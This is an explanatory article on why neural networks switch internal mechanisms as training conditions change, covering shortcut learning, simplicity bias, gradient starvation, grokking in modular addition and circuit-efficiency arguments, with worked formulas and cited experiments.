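# Why neural networks switch between internal mechanisms when training conditions change

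## What does it mean for a network to switch mechanisms?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a toy network may have thousands and a large language model billions. Training sets the weights automatically, favouring right outputs whatever procedure produces them. A network's *mechanism* is the internal procedure by which it turns an input into an output. Usually several mechanisms would produce the right outputs on the same training data, so a network can use one early in training and another later, or different ones on different inputs. A network *switches* mechanisms when a different one comes to dominate its output.

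A network can run two mechanisms side by side, so a switch can be a change in which one dominates. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a case from Pythia 70M, a small language model that writes "4" when a numbered list has reached 3. Researchers traced this behavior to two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item of any ordered list and one that copies elements of lists from earlier in the same text. If further training strengthened one at the expense of the other, the model might well still write "4", and the change would not be visible in the output.

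### Training, transformers and circuits

In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Many training runs also use weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the pull. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe this as pushing the model both to give the correct label a high probability and to keep its weights small. Two mechanisms that fit the data equally well may therefore differ in stability, because one may need larger weights than the other.

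Current language models and many of the small networks that researchers build to study switching are transformers. A transformer represents each token in a sequence (a word, piece of a word or abstract symbol) as a list of numbers called a vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes attention as comparing each vector with the others in the sequence and retrieving the relevant ones, which a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms. Attention usually consists of several parallel units called heads. Each attention or MLP block adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. A *circuit* is the set of heads, neurons and connections that carries out a mechanism.

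### Colour and shape

Suppose a network has to label objects as circles or squares, and in the training pictures every circle is red and every square is blue. It can label them all correctly with either a shape rule or a colour rule. Now let *p* be the share of test pictures in which a circle is blue or a square is red. The shape rule scores 100% at every *p*, while the colour rule scores 1 − *p*, which is 100% at *p* = 0, 95% at *p* = 0.05 and 0% at *p* = 1. Blind guessing would score 50%, so a network that scores 0% is still applying the colour rule as accurately as before, but the rule now gives the wrong answer for every picture.

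Neither training accuracy nor tests on new red circles and blue squares could have distinguished the two networks. Inputs of the kind found in the training data are *in distribution*, and other inputs are *out of distribution*. The two rules give different answers only on out-of-distribution inputs. Colour is a *shortcut* here, a rule that works on the training data through a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the objects moved, because it had learned to classify them by location.

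Networks do pick colour in practice. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on objects whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. They then tried to read each feature from the network's internal activity with a simple linear decoder. In AlexNet, a standard image network, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, it recovered shape less well than it had before training. This is evidence about what information the network holds, which is not quite the same as what its answer depends on. Even before training, the decoder could recover colour perfectly from one layer of AlexNet.

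*Coloured MNIST*, a test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), measures the dependence directly. Each image shows a handwritten digit, labelled by whether it is below five, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A rule based only on the digit would score 75% on every set, while a rule based only on colour would average 85% across the two training sets and score 10% in the test. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, much closer to the colour rule. Colour was also the better predictor during training, so the loss favoured it. That does not explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured colour, since colour and shape were equally reliable in their data.

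### Four triggers of a switch

The most obvious trigger is that the old rule starts to fail. If blue circles appear in the training data, the colour rule produces errors, and gradient descent changes the weights to remove them. The network may then learn the shape rule, but it could instead keep the colour rule and memorise the exceptions one by one, which would also bring training accuracy back to 100%. Even a thorough change of data may leave the old mechanism in place. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) pasted a small box into photographs, at a position that indicated the correct class, and obtained networks that relied on the box alone. They found that plain fine-tuning (further, usually shorter training on new data) can fail to remove this reliance.

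A network can also switch while its current rule still works, if an easier rule becomes available. If all the training pictures had been grey and someone then added colour, the shape rule would still work, but an easier rule based on colour might now work too. Some evidence comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current state sets the probability of each next state. To predict the next state, a network can use the frequencies of single states in the sequence so far, or the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. Pairs predict better, but Park and colleagues suspect that networks learn to use them later because counting them takes a complicated attention head. When they changed the encoding so that one token carried both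 the state and the transition, the phase in which networks identified a familiar chain by single-state frequencies disappeared. They trained a separate network on each encoding, so the result concerns which mechanism networks use under which conditions. It only suggests what one network would do if the encoding changed halfway through training.

More surprisingly, a network can switch mechanisms during training even when the data stays the same. Pearce and colleagues gave a small network 1,200 fixed strings of thirty 1s and 0s and trained it to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. At first it memorised the strings, with large weights on all thirty digits, and its accuracy on unseen strings was no better than chance. Much later, after weight decay had shrunk the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, that accuracy rose sharply. The training loss rose slightly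 just before this, because shrinking the weights made the fit slightly worse. (In modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, a memorising circuit also gives way to a generalising one after a delay.) Longer training can also cause the opposite switch. When trained on an intermediate number of Markov chains, Park and colleagues' networks first learned a mechanism that handles unfamiliar chains, then slowly switched to one that depends on the chains seen in training.

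Finally, a network can switch mechanisms when only its input changes and its weights stay fixed. Park and colleagues found that changing the length of the input sequence was enough to alter which mechanism best described a network's predictions. Adapting to a task from examples in the input is called *in-context learning*, even though the weights don't change. Both mechanisms must already be present in the network, and the input determines which one dominates. The network switches back as soon as the old kind of input returns. Switches caused by a failing rule, a more efficient rule or longer training do change the weights, and in that sense they involve learning.

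How sudden a switch appears depends on what is measured. In the 1s and 0s task, the test loss drops sharply, but Pearce and colleagues found that most of the weights move smoothly from one solution to the other. The loss drops when weight decay removes the last connections to the irrelevant digits.

### How researchers detect a switch

Researchers can't reliably detect a switch between mechanisms from the training loss. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, the loss fell smoothly while the network's predictions shifted from one mechanism to another. Researchers have three better tools for detecting a switch.

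One way to tell which mechanism a network uses is to test it on inputs for which the candidate mechanisms give different answers. A red square is such an input for a network that could be using either colour or shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks label "elephant". Lubana and colleagues use the same idea to define when two networks have the same mechanism, which is when they are insensitive to the same changes of the input. In their experiments, they remove the box pasted onto each photograph, randomise its position, or keep the box and swap the photograph behind it. For Markov chains, the equivalent test is to shuffle the sequence, which preserves the frequencies of single states but destroys the information in pairs. If the predictions barely change, the network was not using pairs.

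Such a test distinguishes only between mechanisms that somebody thought of. Stars and moons differ in location and shape but also in the number of white pixels, and moving the objects around would not reveal a network that counts pixels. Different computations can also give the same answers on every input. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* describes two methods of modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza", that are in theory equally accurate, and different training runs can end in either. The result may also depend on when the network is tested. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) followed the preference for shape over colour in 15 image networks and found that it swung by up to three standard deviations during training, so a single measurement may capture a temporary preference. Finally, a red square is a deliberately unusual input, and an unusual input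 can itself make the network use a different mechanism, so the answer may not show how the network handles ordinary pictures.

Researchers can instead write down an ideal version of each mechanism and compare its outputs with the network's. For the Markov chains there are four. A *memorising* mechanism works out which of the training chains produced the sequence and looks up that chain's table, while a *generalising* one estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, and each of these can use single states or pairs. Gibson and colleagues measure the distance between the network's predictions and each ideal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities coincide. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) used the same measure to follow a switch as it happened: around a sudden drop in the loss, the distance to the pair-counting ideal fell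 and the distance to the single-state ideal rose. Park and colleagues allow for mixtures, and fit

$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_a w_a\, p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1,$$

where $p_a$ is the prediction of ideal mechanism $a$ and $w_a$ its share. The fit is almost perfect in their setting. It still describes outputs only, and a network that carried out some single in-between procedure might produce the same numbers. The method also loses its grip where the ideals resemble one another. Gibson and colleagues report that with a large number of chains, early networks look close to both single-state ideals at once, because both of those predict something near equal odds for every state.

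To find out what happens inside a network, researchers use *ablation*, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring the effect on the output. They can set the part's activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, a technique called activation patching. In Mueller's example, researchers record one component's activity while the model processes "The managers", then insert it while the model processes "The manager". If the model now favours "are" over "is", the component carries information about grammatical number. Gibson and colleagues apply ablation to connections, replacing the signal along each one with its average, and recover a separate circuit for each of the four ideal mechanisms. Their case for a switch is strong because the outputs and the circuits change together.

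Mueller points out that ablation misses causes that are each sufficient alone, which is the case where switching matters most. If a colour circuit and a shape circuit both produce "circle", removing either one changes nothing, which could be misread as evidence that neither does anything. Ablation is even harder to interpret in language models, because the rest of the network responds to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one layer of attention heads is disabled, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete.

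A component that gains influence after another is ablated may have been doing the same thing all along, rather than switching on as a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is often the case. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict. They turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on would contribute nothing new until the signal had dropped far enough. Instead, the contributions were close to a straight line, a constant plus γλ, and the slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 components. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the component opposes the main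 neurons' signal in the intact model too, and ablation removes that opposition. In a second test, on an already mapped circuit in the older model GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line pattern, all with a negative slope. Both tests are narrow, and the components in the first were chosen for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the preprint does not rule out real backups elsewhere.

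## Why does training find the simple solution first?

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to fit data with simple rules before complicated ones. For example, a network may learn colour rather than shape. A solution can also be simple in the sense that training reaches it quickly. One network memorised 1,200 strings of 1s and 0s long before it found the rule about three digits, so its list of answers was simple in that sense, although few people would call a list of 1,200 answers simple.

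### Three meanings of "simple"

A mechanism may be simple because gradient descent reaches it in few steps, because it works with small weights, or because it has a short description. The colour rule is probably simple in all three senses. A lookup table, which stores an answer for each training example, is simple only in the first, because gradient descent can improve each stored answer separately and so makes progress from the start. The table in Pearce and colleagues' network needed large weights and had a long description, since writing down 1,200 yes-or-no answers takes up to 1,200 bits. Specifying which three of the thirty digits matter takes only about 12 bits, because there are 4,060 ways to choose them, and specifying what to do with them takes a few more.

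The three-digit rule is short but slow to learn, because no single digit or pair of digits carries any information about whether the three contain an odd number of 1s. A network that has picked out two of the right digits is no more accurate than before. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) makes this precise with a quantity called leap complexity. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples.) The leap of a rule is, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once before its fit improves. It is three for the three-digit rule, and one for a rule that the network can build up one input at a time. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that depends on the leap, and proves this for one class of functions in two-layer networks.

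English grammar provides another mismatch. A linear rule uses word order, for example by making a verb agree with the nearest noun, while a hierarchical rule uses grammatical structure to find the subject. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) discusses an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler by a Bayesian measure. The objection is that networks learn the linear rule first and some training runs never settle on the hierarchical one, so if the measure is right, the simpler rule takes longer to learn.

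### How a first rule blocks a second

Suppose a network labels circles +1 and squares −1 by the sign of a single output $f$. For a picture with label $y$, the margin $m = yf$ is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss for such a task is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. In one step of gradient descent, the picture pushes any weight $w$ by an amount proportional to

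$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log(1+e^{-m}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5 at $m = 0$, before the network has learned anything. At $m = 5$ it is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth as much. Each picture has a single factor, which scales its effect on the weights of both rules. If the colour rule has raised a picture's margin to 5, that picture's effect on the shape weights is also scaled by 0.0067, even if those weights have hardly moved from their starting values.

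A toy example shows how uneven the result can be. Let $m = 3c + s$, where $c$ and $s$ are the weights on colour and shape, both starting at zero, and colour's signal is three times as strong as shape's. Each step changes $c$ three times as much as $s$, so colour's contribution, $3c$, grows nine times as fast as shape's. When $m$ reaches 5, colour supplies 4.5 of it and shape 0.5. If the training pictures were grey, $m$ would still reach 5 through shape alone, but it would take about ten times as many steps.

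When the colours become random, colour points to the wrong label in half of the pictures. The margin for those pictures is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the factor jumps to 0.98. These pictures push the colour weight $c$ down and the shape weight $s$ up, and the shape rule finally gets a training signal. If every colour were reversed instead, $c$ would fall three times as fast as $s$ rose, and the network would mostly learn a reversed colour rule.

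Even a few failures matter. If 99 pictures have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of −5, the factors of the 99 add up to 0.66, which is less than the single exception's factor of 0.99. The network may still just memorise the exception.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a general definition. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ in the data lowers the trained network's response to $j$:

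$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the final response to feature $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the weights, but they found the same pattern in ordinary ones. In one demonstration, a network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight line just possible, it used the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser made no difference.

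If large margins cause the blocking, keeping them small should let the network learn the second rule. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. On Coloured MNIST, where the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set, an ordinary network scored 23.7% and a penalised one 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network given only grey digits. The penalised network had still learned the colour rule, since it scored 9.4% on coloured images with no digit, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. The result is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the remedy, because they used the test set to help choose the penalty's strength, which nobody could do for a shortcut they didn't know about.

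They also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. It classified 94.6% of all test faces correctly, but only 40.4% of the blond men. Adding the penalty, tuned separately for each class, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three percentage points.

### Experiments on feature preference

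Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. (A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the pixels and compares it with a threshold.) They measured the information that the network's answer $F$ gives about the label $Y$, then subtracted what it still gives to someone who already has the linear classifier's answer $L$:

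$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

On one task with small photographs, $\mu$ was 80% of the network's total when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. For a random classifier equally informative about the label, it was 31%. As training continued, the network outperformed the linear classifier but $\mu$ stayed level, so the later network still got right what the simple rule had got right. This comparison uses only the outputs, and Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the network's actual decision boundary may be very complex even early in training.

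The network in that experiment went on to learn more than the simple solution, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may not. They made artificial examples out of lists of numbers. One number separated the two classes at a single threshold, while the values of each other number fell into five or seven bands that alternated between the classes. Each number on its own predicted the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use it fully, which is one for the threshold, four for five bands and six for seven. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples. With one threshold feature and 249 banded ones, shuffling all 249 did not change how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the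 threshold feature left it no better than chance. When they removed the threshold feature from the data, the networks learned the banded ones with 100% accuracy, so neither capacity nor the amount of data had held them back.

The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

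Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels, while the seven-band features still predicted all of them. The networks continued to use the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy, though, was between 98% and nearly 100%, higher than the simple feature alone allowed. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples, such as by memorising them. Gradient starvation alone doesn't explain this, because the exceptions had a strong training signal and the networks still did not learn the better rule.

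Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a fixed value, so examples beyond that point contribute nothing to the gradient. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally and established it for the same kind of network.

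Hermann and Lampinen measured difficulty differently and also found that networks rely on easier features at the expense of accuracy. Their inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained a feature that a single linear layer could read, and the other half contained one that required a parity calculation, like the rule about three digits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy one matched it 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy one, even though it was the worse predictor, unlike colour in Coloured MNIST. In their experiments with pictures, networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. A linear decoder could recover these features from an untrained network in the same order of ease, so a quick test before training predicted which features the networks would rely on most.

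### The same order in transformers

For a language model, a simple rule is one that uses few words at a time. The model first learns how often single words occur, then pairs, then larger combinations. Researchers call this tendency a *distributional simplicity bias*. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, describes some of the evidence. Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations, and only later more complex patterns. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that language models form a subnetwork for word pairs early in training.

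In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in missing words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They tested it on synthetic copies of the text that preserved only interactions among a limited number of tokens. For about 20 passes through the training data, the loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped falling on copies limited to interactions among a few tokens, but kept falling on copies that included interactions among more tokens. By then, the model was learning only interactions that the simpler copies lacked.

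Rende and colleagues also trained a simplified three-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible using only pairs, then at the lowest value possible using groups of three, before the model learned the full pattern. The layers changed in order from last to first. The researchers derived the reason for this order in a two-layer version. The gradient for the first layer's weights is proportional both to those weights and to the second layer's weights, so it is tiny when all of them start near zero. The second layer also receives the input directly, so it can start learning from pairs immediately. "Simple" here means quick to learn, and the order results from how gradient descent trains this architecture from small starting weights.

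### Short descriptions and more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it were the cheapest way of transmitting the labels of a dataset. A sender first transmits a rule, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then corrects its mistakes, at an average of $D$ bits for each of $N$ examples. The total is $L + ND$. For small $N$ a short, inaccurate rule is cheapest, and a longer, more accurate one takes over at

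$$N = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{D_1 - D_2}.$$

If the longer rule costs 500 bits more and saves 0.1 bits per example, it pays off from 5,000 examples.

To test this, Marty and colleagues added a colour and a watermark to images of handwritten digits as extra clues to the label. The watermarks came from a bank of random patterns, which a network could only memorise. In one setting, networks relied on the colour shortcut when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, more data moved them from shape to the watermark, a shortcut that predicted the training labels better but would fail in a new environment. Enlarging the bank of watermarks, and so the lookup table the network had to memorise, delayed this switch. Across all settings, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.976.

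This doesn't show that networks learn particular rules because those rules have short descriptions. Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ from how much data a network needs to learn a feature, so "short to describe" and "quick to learn" are almost the same in their experiment. They also trained a separate network for each amount of data, so the crossovers are not switches within a single training run.

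### Where does the bias come from?

Gradient starvation explains how a strong feature holds back a weak one, but not why colour is stronger than shape. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the answer in the architecture. To exclude the effects of gradient descent, they gave networks random weights, recorded their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Their measures, which included how rapidly the output varied and how well a standard compression method could shrink it, agreed closely.

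The results depended on the networks' architecture. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Almost all random networks with these units computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With sine or tanh units, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. Connections that skip layers lowered complexity, while multiplying signals together, as attention does, raised it. An untrained GPT-2 also produced fairly repetitive sequences, and changing its units made the sequences more or less repetitive.

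Teney and colleagues found that these differences survive training. On three versions of a modular arithmetic task, a ReLU network solved only the one in which the answer varied most slowly with the input. It could fit the training data perfectly on the other two but failed on new examples. Some networks with other units solved all three. When networks could use a coloured band next to a digit as a shortcut, those with the strongest bias towards simple functions relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate bias did best on the digit. The starting weights seem to matter less, because training still did not produce a complex solution when Teney and colleagues started a ReLU-type network from weights that computed a complex function.

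Some researchers explain good generalisation by the large share of possible weight settings that lead to it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats that large share as a result of simplicity bias, not as a rival explanation. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical theory proves that simple classes of models generalise, and that there is no such proof for the simplicity of one trained model. It also cites an argument, building on *Neural Redshift*, that ReLU networks suit images but not tables of data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that constructs noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn because of simplicity bias.

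Studying random networks can show which functions are common, but not the order in which training finds them. Teney and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add its own bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives evidence that the optimiser matters by comparing gradient descent with SAM, a variant that looks for weights around which the loss stays low. In the transformers the paper analyses, SAM learns the different directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent does, so it has a weaker simplicity bias on the same architecture.

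The data may matter as much as either. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature tend to be simple. *Sometimes I am a Tree* likewise attributes the choice between linear and hierarchical grammar to the training text. Experiments on images give this view some support. Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred shape to texture on artificial images, while standard networks trained on photographs prefer texture, as in the example of the cat with an elephant's skin. Both groups include common image networks, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

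## Why would a network abandon a solution that already fits its training data?

Networks can change substantially after memorising their training examples, even though those examples then affect the weights much less than they did at the start. In 2021, Power and colleagues reported small transformers that memorised tables of arithmetic, did badly on unseen sums for a long time, and then learned to answer those as well, although the data had not changed. This delayed generalisation is known as *grokking*. Pearce and colleagues' network for strings of 1s and 0s is another example.

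### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as the hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers train a network on some of the 12,769 possible addition problems and test it on the rest. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 38 comes after 37.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes one randomly picked training run of a one-layer transformer. By step 200 the network answered every training sum correctly, its weights had reached their largest overall size, and its loss on the test sums had risen. The weights then shrank while the training loss continued to fall. The test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

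In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that such a network treats addition as rotation after grokking. Each number $a$ corresponds to the angle $2\pi k a/113$ on a circle, for some whole number $k$. With $k = 1$, the circle is like a clock face with 113 hours. Turning by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a + b$. Complete turns don't change the position, so the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step.

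The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Its embedding, the table that converts symbols into vectors, supplies these for $a$ and $b$ on a few circles. The attention and MLP blocks then combine them by the usual trigonometric identities, such as

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit, equal to the sum of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$ over its circles. Every cosine is 1 for the right answer, so it gets the highest score.

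One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding a circle with $k = 40$ separates neighbours well, because an answer that is off by one scores −0.61 on that circle. An answer that is off by three still scores 1.91 out of 2 on the two circles together, so a third or fourth circle helps.

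Nanda and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by examining the weights and by removing individual frequencies (values of $k$) from the network's computation. Because they knew what to look for, they could also measure how far the circles had developed at each point in training. They distinguish three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The circles grow gradually during circuit formation, when test accuracy is still poor. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay by noise: on unseen sums the memorising circuit adds arbitrary scores, which drown out the correct ones until training has weakened it. In Varma and colleagues' run, the circles contributed more than the memorising circuit to the logit of the correct answer by about step 1,500, some 2,000 steps before the test loss fell. (Their measure tends to overstate the circles' share.)

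### Circuit efficiency

These measurements show how the new circuit replaces the old one, but not why gradient descent would build it when the old one already works. Varma and colleagues' explanation begins with the quantity that training lowers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the squared norm of the network, the sum of the squares of all its weights, and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, a version of the logistic loss for tasks with more than two possible answers. This loss never quite reaches zero. Once every answer is right, multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 makes the network more confident and always lowers the loss. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which raise the weight decay term, and training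 settles where the two effects balance.

One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Suppose a network has two circuits that both answer every training sum correctly, but one is more efficient. Shifting output to that circuit leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ unchanged and lowers the squared norm of the weights. The total loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

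According to Varma and colleagues, grokking will occur if the task allows both a memorising and a generalising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. They checked this with a simulation that contained two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. Both tables held the right answers to the training examples, but the memorising one held confident wrong answers to the test examples and had twice the norm. Each strength was the product of two numbers. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the other factor, so they could slow the generalising table down by starting one of its factors at 0.005 instead of 1. (Small starting weights also held back the first layer in Rende and colleagues' transformer.)

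The simulation reproduced the curves of a grokking run, with the generalising table growing noticeably only by step 2,500. When Varma and colleagues gave the generalising table the larger norm instead, it never took over. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't show that real networks meet them. Varma and colleagues also leave open why the generalising circuit is slow to learn in a real transformer. This is plausibly because the embedding, the multiplication of sines and cosines and the final scoring are of little use until all three work, just as finding two of the three correct digits was no use in the task with 1s and 0s.

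### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why the circles are more efficient than a memorised table by considering what happens when one sum is added to the training data. A circuit that already gives the right answer to the new sum can stay as it is, but any other circuit has to change, which usually requires more weight. The circles already answer every sum, so they need no extra weight however large the training set becomes. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new sum separately, so it needs more weight as the training set grows.

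Memorising should be more efficient than the circles for fewer than about five sums, but less efficient once there are enough. The *critical dataset size* is the number of training examples at which the two are equally efficient. It resembles the crossover in Marty and colleagues' coding argument, except that efficiency is measured in weights instead of bits. If a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size.

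*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) trained networks on different numbers of modular sums. All the networks memorised their training data within about 500 steps. Networks with too little data only memorised it. Those with barely enough data to generalise did so at around step 3,500, while those with plenty generalised at around step 500, with no noticeable delay after memorising.

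### A linear example

A simple example is a linear model with one private weight for each of $D$ training examples and one weight shared by all of them, where the correct output is always 1. The model can memorise by setting all $D$ private weights to 1, which gives a squared norm of $D$. It can also use the shared weight alone. If that weight's input signal is weak, the weight has to be large, perhaps about 7.1, and its squared norm is then $c = 50$ for any number of examples.

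The model can also mix the two, taking a share $g$ of the output from the rule and $1-g$ from memory. Scaling a weight by $g$ scales its square by $g^2$, so the mixture costs

$$(1-g)^2 D + g^2 c,$$

which is lowest at

$$g = \frac{D}{D+c}.$$

With $c = 50$, the rule's share is 0.91 for 500 examples, 0.5 for 50 and 0.09 for 5. The critical dataset size is therefore 50, but the share changes gradually around it. The strength of weight decay doesn't appear in the formula because it scales the penalty on both solutions by the same factor.

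The example describes only where training ends. Plain gradient descent from zero weights would build up the two solutions in these same proportions from the first step. Grokking would not occur, because nothing in the example makes the rule slow to learn.

### Why deeper networks can switch sharply

In a network with $k$ layers of ReLU units and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^k$. Scaling a circuit's output by $w$ therefore requires multiplying its weights by only $w^{1/k}$, which multiplies its squared norm by $w^{2/k}$. In the linear example, $k = 1$ and the squared norm changes by a factor of $w^2$.

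If two equally efficient circuits each provide half the output, their combined squared weight norm is $2 \times (1/2)^{2/k}$ times that of one circuit providing all of it. This ratio is 0.5 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$ and 1.41 for $k = 4$, so sharing the output lowers the norm in a shallow network but raises it in a deep one.

Varma and colleagues prove the general result for circuits that have separate weights and give identical logits on the training data. Below $k = 2$, the cheapest arrangement is a mixture in which each circuit's share is proportional to its squared norm raised to the power $-k/(2-k)$. From $k = 2$ upwards, the most efficient circuit provides the entire output. With $c = 50$ as before, the rule's share would be:

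| Training examples | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1 |

At $k = 3$, ten examples more or fewer than the critical size decide everything.

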